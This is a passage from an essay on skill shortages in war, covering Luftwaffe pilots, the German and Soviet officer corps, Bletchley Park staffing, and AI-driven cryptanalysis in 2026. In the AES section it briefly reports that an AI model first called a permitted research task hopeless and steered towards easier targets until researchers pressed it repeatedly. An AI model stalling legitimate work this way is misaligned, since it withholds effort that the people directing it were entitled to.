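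The war at night also suggests that escorts mattered a great deal. German night fighter crews had training problems too, and lost close to 15% of their number each month in early 1944. But British bombers flew to Berlin without effective fighter protection, and by the end of March the Germans were shooting down too many of them for such raids to continue. Improved radar and upward-firing guns also helped the Germans. An air force with many poorly trained crews could still win if it had suitable equipment and the enemy's bombers had no effective escort.

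Fuel is the hardest factor to separate from skill, but the dates help. American bombers began their sustained attack on Germany's synthetic fuel plants on 12 May 1944. The fighter force had already lost about 17% to 22% of its pilots each month from January to April, so those raids cannot explain the losses of the winter and early spring. Fuel shortages had held back training in 1942, but supplies improved in 1943. Germany's special reserve of aviation fuel grew from about 34,000 tons in November 1943 to about 120,000 in May 1944. Germany could probably have given the schools more fuel that winter by storing less.

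After May, the effects of fuel and pilot quality can't really be separated. In early June the Luftwaffe's high command warned that it had barely enough fuel for the most essential training. Flying schools were closing by midsummer, and by the end of July the raids had knocked out 98% of Germany's capacity to make aviation fuel. The shortage kept trained pilots on the ground and prevented new ones from learning. The Luftwaffe also lost pilots defending the plants, which Carl Spaatz, the American commander who pressed for the attacks, had counted on.

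The Luftwaffe could still occasionally mount a large operation. On 2 November 1944 it sent up 490 fighters against a raid on the fuel industry. It lost 120 fighters, with 70 pilots killed or wounded, while the Americans lost about 40 bombers. The German fighters had fuel that day, so the fuel shortage can explain the result only through the training their pilots had missed, and American strength in the air would have made the battle difficult for good pilots too.

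Neither Murray nor Davie treats skill as the only limit on the Luftwaffe. Murray calls the loss of pilots and skilled aircrew "perhaps the most important factor" in its destruction, but he also writes in the same book that Germany lost the battle for air superiority because it had lost the battle of production between 1940 and 1942. Davie lists too few aircraft, poor pilot training and outdated designs as causes, and credits Allied intelligence studies written just after the war with identifying the main ones.

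Murray's two verdicts are compatible if Germany's shortage of skilled pilots was largely a result of being outnumbered. A force that fights a much larger enemy loses pilots quickly and has to shorten its training courses to replace them. Better management of the schools would have slowed the decline in skill and given Germany more good pilots in early 1944, when fuel was not yet the main obstacle. American losses would then have been higher. But Germany would probably still have lost control of its airspace, because it began the year with about 1,100 serviceable fighters against an enemy that could lose 226 bombers in a week and keep attacking.

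## Rebuilding an officer corps: Germany from 1919 and the Soviet Union from 1937

The German and Soviet armies ran short of officers in peacetime because they grew faster than they could train leaders, whereas Japan's naval air service and the Luftwaffe ran short of skilled people largely because they lost them in battle. The German army had fewer than 4,000 officers in the spring of 1933 and about 89,000 by the end of 1939, more than half of them reservists. It built this force around a small core trained for the purpose. The Soviet army was already short of officers in 1937, when it began to dismiss them in large numbers while also expanding. By the time Germany invaded in June 1941, half of Soviet officers had served for two years or less.

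### The army that Versailles allowed

After the First World War, the Allies wanted Germany to have an army that could keep order and guard the borders but not attack other countries. The Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and abolished the General Staff. These limits appear in the U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, an annotated text of the treaty.

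The Allies also tried to stop Germany from building a trained reserve. The treaty articles in the U.S. State Department's *Recruiting and military training* required privates and sergeants to enlist for 12 years and new officers for 25, and allowed no more than 5% of either group to leave early in any year. An army of 100,000 one-year conscripts releases 100,000 trained men annually, while an army of the same size with 12-year terms releases about 8,000, plus a few thousand who leave early. The treaty also banned conscription, barred former officers from military exercises, and allowed only one officer school for each branch, such as the infantry or artillery.

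These rules partly worked. Army planners warned in 1925 that from 1931 they would have too few trained age groups to mobilise, according to Deist's study of German rearmament, *Zum Problem der deutschen Aufrüstung 1933-1936* (1977). But the rules also gave the army time to train its people thoroughly, and it could choose them with care, since the old army had about 227,000 officers and the new one needed 4,000.

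The new army trained the men of each rank so well that they could also serve in the rank above, according to *Auswahl und Ausbildung junger Offiziere 1930–1945* (Richhardt, 2002), a dissertation on how the German forces chose and trained young officers. Privates could serve as sergeants and, in some circumstances, sergeants could serve as officers. The whole army was in effect a cadre, which its planners expected to triple from 100,000 men to 300,000 and from seven infantry divisions to 21.

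Germany also broke the treaty by hiding weapons and training an illegal paramilitary force, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty*. In the late 1920s it trained some of its future leaders on aircraft and tanks in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not see them.

### From seven divisions to 36

In December 1933 the French ambassador in Berlin, André François-Poncet, reportedly argued that France could let Germany have an army of 200,000 or even 250,000 men, because Germany would need at least six years to train enough officers for it. Richhardt points out that Germany used those six years to find officers for an army of 2.5 million.

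The German army grew faster than it had planned. A plan from 1932, before Hitler took power, would have increased the professional army to 144,000 men by 1938 and given 85,000 others three months' training each year. In December 1933 the army decided to have 300,000 men in peacetime by the spring of 1938. Five months later Hitler asked for that number by April 1935. In March 1935 he brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions, which would need about 550,000 men.

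Werner von Fritsch, who commanded the army, and Ludwig Beck, its chief of staff, tried to slow the expansion and at first planned to finish it in the autumn of 1939. They did not object to its size. Deist found that a staff study had called for 30 to 36 divisions ten days before Hitler's announcement. Fritsch and Beck then gave way on the timing, and the army had 36 infantry divisions and three armoured ones by the autumn of 1936.

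The army gained soldiers much faster than officers. By October 1934 it had 240,000 men, well over twice as many as in early 1933, but the number of officers had risen by only a little more than a third, to 5,202. Some of those officers also had to train men for the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force and a rival of the army. In June 1933 Hitler had told the SA to prepare 250,000 of its members as a reserve within a year, and the army sent instructors to SA camps. Deist writes that this and other commitments exhausted the army's training capacity. The army planned to recall the instructors by the spring of 1934 to concentrate on its own expansion.

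### Where the officers came from

The army found its additional officers in several places, and most of these sources had a drawback.

The cadre system had prepared sergeants as a reserve of future officers. The army promoted 400 of them to officer rank in the autumn of 1934 and perhaps 1,500 by 1939, though one historian considers the second figure too high. Many did well as company or battalion officers, and 79 former sergeants eventually became generals or admirals. But the best sergeants were the most likely to apply, so each round of promotions left the army short of good sergeants.

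The army also recalled about 1,800 officers who had left after the First World War. Most had been out of touch with military life for up to 17 years. They took command of companies and battalions while still learning modern methods themselves, and taught their men outdated ones, with a great deal of parade drill. Richhardt judges that they did not ease the training burden until years later. Less fit veterans, about 6,000 of them by 1939, took over headquarters and administrative posts, which freed younger officers to lead troops.

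About 2,500 officers came from the armed police, and 1,600 from the Austrian army after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. Both groups brought soldiers who also needed officers. The Austrians brought some 60,000 men, about 37 for each officer, so they did not ease the shortage.

Most of the new junior officers came through the officer schools. Before 1933 the army took in at most 200 officer cadets in a normal year, and from 1937 it took about 2,200. It cut training from two and a half years for cadets who joined in 1932 to two years for those who joined in 1933. School-leavers were scarce because few children had been born during the First World War, so in 1937 secondary schools let two year groups leave at once, which gave the army enough applicants for two intakes. The army even invited people it had rejected in 1934 to apply again.

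Richhardt's figures show that the results were uneven across the ranks. They exclude the recalled veterans in administrative posts, as well as doctors and other specialists.

| | May 1932 | October 1935 | October 1937 | August 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenants | 638 | 1,031 | 3,592 | 6,061 |
| First lieutenants | 1,275 | 1,704 | 1,637 | 3,176 |
| Captains | 1,097 | 2,325 | 2,614 | 6,232 |

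The German army had a shortage of first lieutenants, which Richhardt compares to a wasp's waist. New lieutenants had not yet served long enough for promotion, the Luftwaffe had taken some officers, and nearly all the police officers had joined as captains or above. The shortage later moved up the ranks, like the one Junor describes among American pilots, and made it harder to find battalion commanders.

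### How good the new officers were

In June 1936 the general staff calculated that the army would need 33,950 officers in 1941 and would have 20,800. At the planned rate of recruitment, it would not close the gap until 1950. Fritsch asked for "further extraordinary measures".

The staff wanted more time, so it had reason to make the problem look serious. Within about a week in 1933, planners asked for officers to make up 7% of the army, cut the figure to 3%, and then settled on 4%. Richhardt thinks the first number was a bargaining position, since the old 100,000-man army had managed with less than 4% and West Germany's later army with about 3%. But by 1936 officers made up only 2.6% of the army, even with the recalled veterans, and many of the officers were new to the job.

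Complaints about the quality of German officers are harder to dismiss. In October 1937 the army's officer schools tested their new cadets and found such poor spelling, grammar and general knowledge that they sent 20 of the papers to the education ministry. An officer who umpired exercises reported that other officers were badly trained, and his report reached both Beck and Fritsch. The navy's examiners admitted accepting some mediocre applicants because the navy needed more officers. Fritsch and Beck both opposed expanding so fast that professional standards fell, according to *Impact of German Military Resistance Movements upon Field Commanders* (Hardesty, 1964), a US Army thesis generally sympathetic to the German officers.

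In the summer of 1938 Beck warned that attacking Czechoslovakia would lead to a war with Britain and France that Germany would lose, and he resigned that August. His warning concerned Germany's allies and raw materials as well as its army, so it is weak evidence about the officers. The invasion of Poland in September 1939 tested them directly. Germany won in about five weeks, but the army was dissatisfied with the performance of much of its infantry. In November its commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, told Hitler that some troops had lacked discipline and the will to attack. The army spent the winter retraining.

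Germany then defeated France in six weeks, which discredited the officers who had expected a disaster. They may still have been right about the army's faults, because to win in 1940 it only had to be better led than its opponents, even if it was less well led than the army of 1932.

Equipment, as well as officers, limited the German army too. Deist notes that after 1933 planners stopped matching the number of men to the supply of weapons, and had no equipment programme for the 63 divisions they wanted in wartime. Another thousand experienced officers in 1936 would have improved conscripts' training but not given them tanks or ammunition.

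### The purge of the Red Army

In May 1937 the NKVD, the Soviet political police, arrested Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other senior officers on false charges of a fascist-backed conspiracy. In early June, as the historian Peter Whitewood describes, Stalin and the army's leaders called for a search for accomplices, and arrests spread through the officer corps.

The Soviet army lost officers to the purges in two ways, according to *The Red Army and the Great Purges* (2009). The police arrested some of them. Local branches of the Communist Party expelled many more, often for knowing someone under suspicion, and the army then discharged them. Moscow did not control these expulsions, and they did not always lead to prison or death.

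According to a 2014 HistoryNet article by the American historian Roger Reese, the Soviet army discharged 15,426 officers between June and December 1937, and the police arrested 2,238. In 1938 the army discharged another 11,178 for having German, Polish, Latvian or other foreign backgrounds. By the end of the purge there had been more than 9,500 arrests.

The army discharged a larger share of its senior officers than of its lower ranks. In 1937 and 1938 it discharged 52 corps commanders, 123 division commanders, 264 brigade commanders and 897 colonels, along with 1,385 political officers of similar rank.

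Many of these people came back. By mid-1940 the army had reinstated nearly a third of the officers who were expelled from the party and discharged, and by the end of 1941 the police had released more than a third of those they had arrested. One lieutenant, Sigismund Torgovskii, had gone to prison as a Polish spy because he was born in a part of Poland that Russia once ruled. He appealed by letter and was back in the army within a year.

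Meanwhile the Soviet army grew from 1.3 million people in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941. In 1939 alone it set up 111 infantry divisions. The shortage of officers grew along with the army until 1940.

| Date | Officers short |
|---|---|
| Early 1937, before the purge | 10,000 |
| January 1938 | 39,100 |
| End of 1938 | 73,000 |
| March 1940 | 125,000 |
| June 1941 | 67,000 |

The army reduced the shortage partly by shortening its courses. Before 1937 most young officers had spent four years at a military school. About half of the 158,147 officers it commissioned in 1938 and 1939 had trained for six months or less, and most of the rest for one or two years. Lieutenants as young as 19 commanded companies and even battalions.

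### Purge or expansion

After Stalin's death in 1953, Soviet historians blamed the purge for the defeats of 1941 and described its victims as the army's best officers. Western estimates of the number removed long ran as high as 50,000 out of 100,000. Reese has disputed this account since 1992. Using figures from Russian archives, he puts the share of officers removed at no more than 12.5% even at the worst point, partly because the army added almost 14,000 officers in 1937 and 57,000 in 1938.

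He also doubts that the purge removed the best officers. Many senior officers had almost no formal military education. They had won their posts as young men in the Russian Civil War, in which armies used little modern technology. Some very able commanders survived the purge, including Georgy Zhukov and Aleksandr Vasilevsky. In his view, the army grew too fast for any officer corps to cope, and officers moved to new jobs before they had learned their old ones. He still concludes that the purge and the expansion together crippled the army's leadership.

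Other historians give the purge more weight. Whitewood (2012), in *The Red Army and the Terror*, writes that the purge gutted the officer corps and affected at least 35,000 army leaders. That figure does not necessarily contradict Reese, because it appears to count everyone the army discharged or the police arrested, including those who later returned. According to a UChicago Harris summary of research by the economist Konstantin Sonin and others, historians have often blamed the army's poor response to the invasion on the loss of the high command.

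Between early 1937 and January 1938 the officer shortage grew by about 29,000. Discharges and arrests from June to December 1937 came to at most 17,700, so the purge could explain up to about 60% of that increase. It explains much less of the later shortage. In March 1940 the army would have been short of about 90,000 officers even if all of Whitewood's 35,000 had still been serving.

But senior officers were harder to replace than junior ones. A six-month course could produce a junior lieutenant but not a corps commander, and the Red Army lost 52 corps commanders in two years. The purge probably did the most harm among senior officers, while the army's expansion caused most of the shortage of junior ones.

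Reese's point about the survivors is also weaker than it looks, because Zhukov's success does not show that the officers who were killed would have done worse. By Reese's own account, the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, gave Stalin a list of some 300 officers to remove. Voroshilov wanted to defeat Tukhachevsky's group, who favoured tanks and aircraft over cavalry. The purge may not have removed the best officers overall, but it removed some of those who had thought most about modern war.

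The army had other problems in 1941 besides its officers. New regiments waited for rifles, artillery and even boots, and the German attack destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground in the first week. Reese thinks the speed of the war did the most damage. But the army had plenty of privates. For 1940 to 1942, it estimated it would need another 438,000 officers and 980,000 sergeants to lead them.

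### Learning during the war

Soviet command had improved a great deal by 1943. Zhukov and Vasilevsky helped plan the November 1942 encirclement at Stalingrad. The following summer, Stalin accepted his commanders' advice to let the Germans attack first at Kursk, where the Red Army had prepared deep defences. It stopped the attack and then went on the offensive. One of the main commanders in both battles was Konstantin Rokossovsky, whom the NKVD had arrested in 1937 and released in 1940.

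Officers also gained more authority over their units in October 1942, when Stalin stopped political commissars from sharing command with them. He interfered less in operations than in 1941, when he had several generals shot after the first defeats.

The Soviet army suffered enormous losses while gaining this experience. According to official Russian figures published in 1993, it lost about 3.1 million people killed, captured or missing in the last six months of 1941, 3.3 million in 1942 and 2.3 million in 1943. Over the whole war, about 8.7 million members of the Soviet armed forces died. About a million officers were killed, captured or went missing, more than twice as many as the army had in June 1941.

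Nobody can say how many of these people better officers at the start of the war would have saved, because surprise, poor equipment and Stalin's own decisions also caused many of the losses. Better command helped the Red Army win its later battles, but so did having many more tanks, guns and lorries by 1943. Larger numbers alone can't explain those victories, because the army had far more tanks than the Germans in June 1941 and lost most of them within months.

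The Soviet Union could survive learning this way because it had a large population and enough territory to retreat for hundreds of miles. Its schools kept producing officers during the retreat. A smaller country would probably have lost the war before its officers had learned enough.

### Judgment, trust and authority

Constant transfers between units weakened the Red Army's officer corps even when the officers who moved were competent. An officer works through other people, so he is less effective in a new unit until he knows them. A good pilot, by contrast, can fly well on his first day in a new squadron.

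Officers also need judgment, since they often have to decide before they know enough. The German army developed it by making people practise the job above their own. A sergeant who had learned to think like an officer could take over if the officer died, or act sensibly when no orders came. Biddle's modern system requires the same of junior leaders. The Soviet purge probably discouraged officers from using their judgment. Accusers could denounce an officer for almost any kind of military inefficiency, so he had good reason to wait for orders rather than risk a mistake. Some governments deliberately accept this harm because they fear a coup more than a defeat.

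Trust between officers takes time to grow, and a shorter course cannot speed it up. The German personnel office did not at first accept former police officers as full officers, even when they performed well. It wanted a pause in rearmament so that its officers could get to know one another and learn to think by the same standards. An officer who has to rely on a neighbouring unit needs some idea of what its commander will do. Snobbery also played some part, because the office worried about the former police officers' social background.

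The purge damaged the authority even of officers whom nobody had accused, because authority depends on the people who obey. Soviet newspapers and radio had told soldiers for two years that traitors and spies were hiding among their commanders, and Reese argues that this made soldiers more ready to suspect their own commanders. A colonel who had kept all his knowledge of tactics could still have led his regiment less well in 1941 than in 1936. Reese adds that such effects are hard to measure, and the figures for shortages don't include them.

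Software could therefore take over some parts of an officer's work more easily than others. Headquarters staff read reports, plan routes and supplies, and draft orders, and much of this is work with data. An army that had to set up 111 divisions in a year would have gained a great deal from copies of a good staff officer. It would still have needed people whom soldiers would follow into danger, which is one reason some writers expect AI to make human judgment more valuable. Soldiers may come to trust software that is often right, though one bad failure could undo that trust. Building it would take time, just as the German army took years to accept its police officers, about 260 of whom eventually became generals.

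## Codebreakers, from Bletchley Park to AI in 2026

A codebreaker's skill should be easier to copy than an officer's, and Britain and the United States partly copied it during the Second World War. Each began with a few dozen experts and built an organisation of about 10,000 people, most of whom could not have broken a cipher on their own. By the autumn of 1941, British codebreaking was short of typists and clerks as well as experts. In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography that human specialists had missed, but reading an enemy's messages every day takes much more than such discoveries.

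### From a few dozen people to thousands

Britain set up its codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, in 1919. In 1920 it had six senior staff, 18 junior staff and 28 clerks, according to an index of sources on the website Codes and Ciphers. It moved to Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, when war began in 1939, and roughly quadrupled in size over 16 months. By January 1945 it had 8,955 people (Smith, 2021, *Bletchley Park and Big Science*), more than 170 times as many as in 1920.

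Most of the new staff were not codebreakers. More than half of the agency's people came from the armed forces, including thousands of women from the Women's Royal Naval Service (the Wrens) and the Women's Auxiliary Air Force. The Wrens mostly ran codebreaking machines, and the air force women mostly ran communications equipment.

| Date | Wrens | Women's Auxiliary Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 159 | 162 |
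| December 1942 | 613 | 400 |
| Late 1944 | 2,546 | 1,553 |

These figures leave out the people who collected the messages. A separate network of listening stations employed about 10,000 more, and one of the largest stations needed some 1,300 operators for 196 radio sets.

The US Army's codebreaking service grew even faster. It began in 1930 with seven people under William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker. It had about 330 when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and more than 10,000 by the end of the war, many of them civilian women.

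### Shorter training

Both countries saved time by recruiting people who already had part of the skill. Before the war, the British agency had mostly hired linguists, historians and classicists, who were good with words and letter patterns. Breaking machine ciphers also required mathematicians. Smith dates their recruitment to 1929 at the latest, while Codes and Ciphers lists Peter Twinn, in 1938, as the first. Either way, the agency clearly had few of them before the war. In January 1939 the head of the agency, Alastair Denniston, ran training courses for university teachers. This gave him a reserve of partly trained people before the war began, which the Japanese navy never had for its pilots.

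Friedman wrote down much of the craft of codebreaking. In the 1930s the US Army could afford only a handful of codebreakers, and its school trained very few officers at a time. But Friedman's textbooks progressed from simple ciphers to difficult ones, and the Army used his material in correspondence courses for reserve officers. One teacher could reach far more people than would fit in a classroom, and the Army could see which of them had a talent for the work. Unlike carrier landings, codebreaking can be practiced on paper at home, so the courses could include practice too.

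British codebreakers were short of people who could read Japanese when the war in the Pacific began. Language teachers thought a useful course would take years, but John Tiltman, a senior codebreaker who had taught himself some Japanese, believed six months would be enough. The first course opened in Bedford in early 1942 under Oswald Tuck, a retired naval officer. Most of the students were young classicists, who had already learned difficult languages from books. They studied the written Japanese of military messages and spent little time on conversation, which they would not need.

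Tiltman left out parts of the language that his students could do without, whereas the Luftwaffe cut flying practice that its pilots needed. Beginners at Bletchley were also safer. An experienced colleague could correct a bad translation, but a new pilot who made a mistake might be killed before he could learn from it.

### How the bombes worked

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on a machine called Enigma. When an operator pressed a key, current passed through a plugboard and a set of rotating wheels, and a lamp lit up under a different letter. The wheels moved with each press, so the same letter could come out differently each time. To read the message, the receiver needed a machine with the same settings, which usually changed every day.

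The German army and air force used three wheels from a set of five, in any order, and each wheel could start in 26 positions. The number of arrangements was

(5 × 4 × 3) × (26 × 26 × 26) = 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560

The plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, multiplied this by about 150 trillion. No staff could try every setting by hand.

Codebreakers began by guessing what part of a message said, and they called the guess a crib. German operators often sent reports with the same opening words, so someone who knew the earlier messages might guess the start of a new one. Alan Turing, a mathematician who joined the agency at the outbreak of war, designed an electromechanical machine called a bombe to test cribs, and his colleague Gordon Welchman improved it.

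The bombe checked each wheel position for contradictions. It started from one assumed plugboard connection and traced the consequences through the crib. If they required one letter to connect to two others, the assumption was wrong. If every possible assumption about that connection failed, the wheel position was wrong too. The machine could therefore reject positions without trying all 150 trillion plugboard settings. It stopped at the few positions that passed, and staff tested those. Once staff had the right settings, typists could decode the other messages that used the same key.

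This method divided the work among people with different skills. Codebreakers chose the crib and worked out how to set up the bombe. Wrens then set it up and ran it, and they could use Turing's method without being able to invent it or even fully understand it. Typists decoded the messages, translators put them into English, and others recorded the contents on cards so that codebreakers could find cribs for the next day. The main card index alone needed about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians.

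The agency's codebreakers and translators kept some of the informality of a university and were free to approach a problem as they liked. But managers found some of the machine work so dull that they decided to introduce "factory methods" for it.

The bombes copied one part of an expert's skill, but building and running them took a lot of material and labor. Each contained around 10 miles of wire and a million soldered connections, and needed ten operators to run around the clock. By 1945 the agency had about 200 bombes, which would have required some 2,000 operators, and it could also use more than 100 in the United States.

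### Twenty typists

On 21 October 1941, Turing, Welchman and two other senior codebreakers, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, wrote directly to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, after months of asking for more staff through the usual channels without success. Turing, Welchman and colleagues' *Letter to Winston Churchill (1941)* (2004) is unusually good evidence about the bottleneck, because the experts themselves listed what they lacked.

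They asked for typists and clerks, not more experts. The section that worked on German army and air force messages had been unable to decode all its traffic from the Middle East since May, because it was short of trained typists and its decoding staff were tired. About 20 more typists would have solved the problem. On the naval side, the punch-card section had stopped working at night, which delayed finding the daily naval keys by at least 12 hours. To restart the night shift, it needed about 20 clerks, who needed no training.

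A shortage of typists delayed the decoding of Middle East messages. Radio operators were collecting the messages and codebreakers knew how to attack the cipher, but undecoded messages were piling up at the typists' desks. Another mathematician of Turing's ability would not have cleared the backlog. The shortage of junior staff also wasted skilled people's time. In July the navy had promised Wrens to test the bombes' results, but they had not arrived, so people needed for other jobs were doing the testing.

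Churchill ordered his chief military assistant, General Hastings Ismay, to give the codebreakers everything they wanted "on extreme priority". By 18 November, Ismay could report that staff were arriving quickly, according to The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park*. Britain already had suitable typists and clerks, but other departments had not sent them to Bletchley. The codebreakers thought officials struggled to see why their section mattered because it was so small and needed so little. The government could largely fix the shortage within a month because it was mainly a failure of organisation. Producing 20 experienced codebreakers, or 20 carrier pilots, would have taken longer, whatever Churchill ordered.

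Bombes may have been scarcer than the letter suggests. The four men told Churchill that they were "well supplied" with them, but Smith reports that the agency had as few as six in late summer 1941 and that its sections fought over them. The men credited the supply to Edward Travis, the deputy head, and took care not to criticise him, so they had some reason to overstate it. Milner-Barry later remembered that bombes also began to arrive faster after the letter, which suggests there had been too few. They were slow to build, partly because few people had the skills.

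Both accounts can be right. The agency's existing bombes were finding more keys for the Middle East traffic than its typists could use, while other sections could still have used more bombes to find other keys. As the agency added bombes, it needed more Wrens to run them and more people to translate and distribute the results. Disputes over machines and shortages of labour helped to end Denniston's time as head in February 1942.

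### Breaks that needed an expert

Typists were useful only after somebody had worked out how to break the cipher. By 1939 the British agency had largely given up on the German military's versions of Enigma. Frank Birch, one of its veterans, heard at the start of the war that all German codes were unbreakable and not worth putting experts onto. He later blamed such defeatism for some of the delay. The agency changed its approach after learning that Polish codebreakers had already succeeded, partly by using machines.

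Breaking other ciphers also depended on a few exceptional people, whom hundreds of extra clerks could not have replaced. In 1941 a German operator using a new Lorenz cipher machine sent two versions of a long message with the same settings. Tiltman used the mistake to recover the text of both. Bill Tutte, a young chemist turned mathematician, then worked out the machine's structure, though nobody at Bletchley had seen one. In the United States, Friedman's team took about 18 months to do something similar for the cipher machine that Japanese diplomats used.

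These discoveries did not have to happen often. Once Tutte had described the Lorenz machine, engineers and other codebreakers could build on his work. A team under the telephone engineer Tommy Flowers built Colossus, one of the first programmable electronic computers, in 11 months. Wrens eventually operated ten Colossus machines, which helped to find the Lorenz settings. A codebreaker who finds a method can make himself partly unnecessary, unlike a pilot, who has to be present for every flight.

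Skill alone was not always enough to break a new cipher. In February 1942 German submarines in the Atlantic began to use an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could read almost none of their messages for about ten months, even though it already had many of its best people and some bombes. It recovered after British sailors took codebooks from a sinking submarine, U-559, which gave the codebreakers the cribs they needed.

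Rare expertise was therefore the tightest limit when the agency faced a cipher it did not understand, but its daily work was more often limited by a shortage of clerks, typists or machines. Germany's enemies could also use one successful method against thousands of messages, because thousands of German operators relied on the same design. A widely used cipher is a copied design, so its users share any weakness it has.

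### An AI result against HAWK

Besides hiding messages, modern cryptography provides digital signatures, which show that a message or piece of software comes from its stated source and that nobody has altered it. A large enough quantum computer would make many of the signatures in use today easy to forge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore been choosing replacements by publishing candidates and inviting researchers to attack them.

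One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it. One researcher worked with several copies of the model, which exchanged ideas and tested them. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in the kind of mathematics HAWK uses, and mostly advised on organising the work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

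The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, so its designers would have had to double the size of its keys to restore the intended security. For a small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. But small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it from the competition, as Wetmore (2026) notes in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*. Nobody had to change any working system, because HAWK was not yet in use.

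The result is strong evidence that software can now do some work that would otherwise require a top cryptographer. The HAWK team helped check it, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Anthropic released code that carries out the attack. The $100,000 cost is a less certain guide to what future discoveries will cost. Anthropic published its strongest results, so a typical attempt may produce much less for the same money. The figure also covers only running the model, not the much larger cost of developing it.

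Other tests suggest that the ability extends beyond one lucky case. Anthropic and university researchers built a benchmark of 191 codebreaking tasks. The Hacker News reports that five AI models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier group, and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group. These results provide little evidence of how the models would fare against the most carefully studied ciphers, though Anthropic also tried one of those.

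That cipher was AES, which protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. Researchers often study weaker versions of it, with fewer rounds of scrambling, to judge the full version's margin of safety. Claude sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack remains completely impractical, and the version in use has ten rounds.

At first the model's answers described the task as hopeless, as some British officials had described Enigma. It proposed easier targets until a researcher had told it repeatedly to look for something new. The model then developed the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was right.

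Some discoveries are much easier to check than others. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a small version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the AES result is harder to check because nobody can carry out the full attack. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem describes the actual cipher correctly.

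Wartime codebreakers could often check a key easily, because the right one turned meaningless letters into readable German. This is one reason AI may be better suited to codebreaking than to command. A model can test thousands of possible attacks on a cipher and keep the ones that work, but an army cannot test thousands of ways to lead a regiment into battle. Where no such test exists, the bottleneck may become people who can judge the results, as Anthropic expects to happen in academic cryptography.

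### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

The results announced in December 2026 may be more serious because they affect systems that people already use. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing bugs in the code would not remove them.

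The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum cryptography standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They had already told the US government about the findings. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

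The US government had given its first public warning on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive American systems, issued a statement with two other agencies about discoveries by AI companies. The agencies wrote that the discoveries did not "present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

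These messages were easy to misread together. The NSA also told operators to remove several widely used encryption methods from those networks, but the government had never approved the methods for that use, and the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common families of cryptography, was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes both warnings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that markets reacted badly to a week of conflicting messages, and that the government and the companies coordinated their statements on 5 December to calm fears.

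Some people also confused the weaknesses in the joint statement with an unrelated Anthropic result. On 30 November the company had published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind some of the new standards. It said the attack had no practical consequences for current systems but reduced its long-term confidence in them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's research. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that it was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The prime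 minister's office also considered the risk serious but not imminent, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

Both governments confirmed the weaknesses, so they are very likely real, but the confirmation does not show how much computing power or time an attacker would need to exploit them. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", which suggests that exploiting the weaknesses would take a state's resources, but he gave no details.

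Defenders also need time, because they must find the old cryptography in their systems, replace it and sometimes buy new hardware. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. An American order from June 2026 requires the most important government systems to change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. If AI can find a weakness in days but governments need years to replace the affected systems, the people who can replace them become more valuable.

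The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in the hope of decrypting it later. New cryptography can protect future messages but not copies of old ones that an enemy has already stored, so some of the damage may already be beyond repair.

### Discovery and daily intelligence

The 2026 results involve discovering weaknesses, so they are closer to Tutte's work on the Lorenz machine than to the daily work of the typists and Wrens. The HAWK result is an especially limited guide to intelligence work, because nobody was using HAWK to protect real traffic. HAWK was also a signature scheme, so breaking it could have let an attacker forge signatures but not read messages.

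The December discoveries could be useful to an intelligence service because they concern cryptography in use, but the service would still have to collect the right traffic from radio, cables or computers. AI agents that break into networks may help with this. The attack also has to take little enough time and computing power to use repeatedly. Someone then has to find the few important messages, work out what they mean and get the information to a commander before it is out of date. At Bletchley, a 12-hour delay in finding the naval keys was serious enough to mention to the prime minister.

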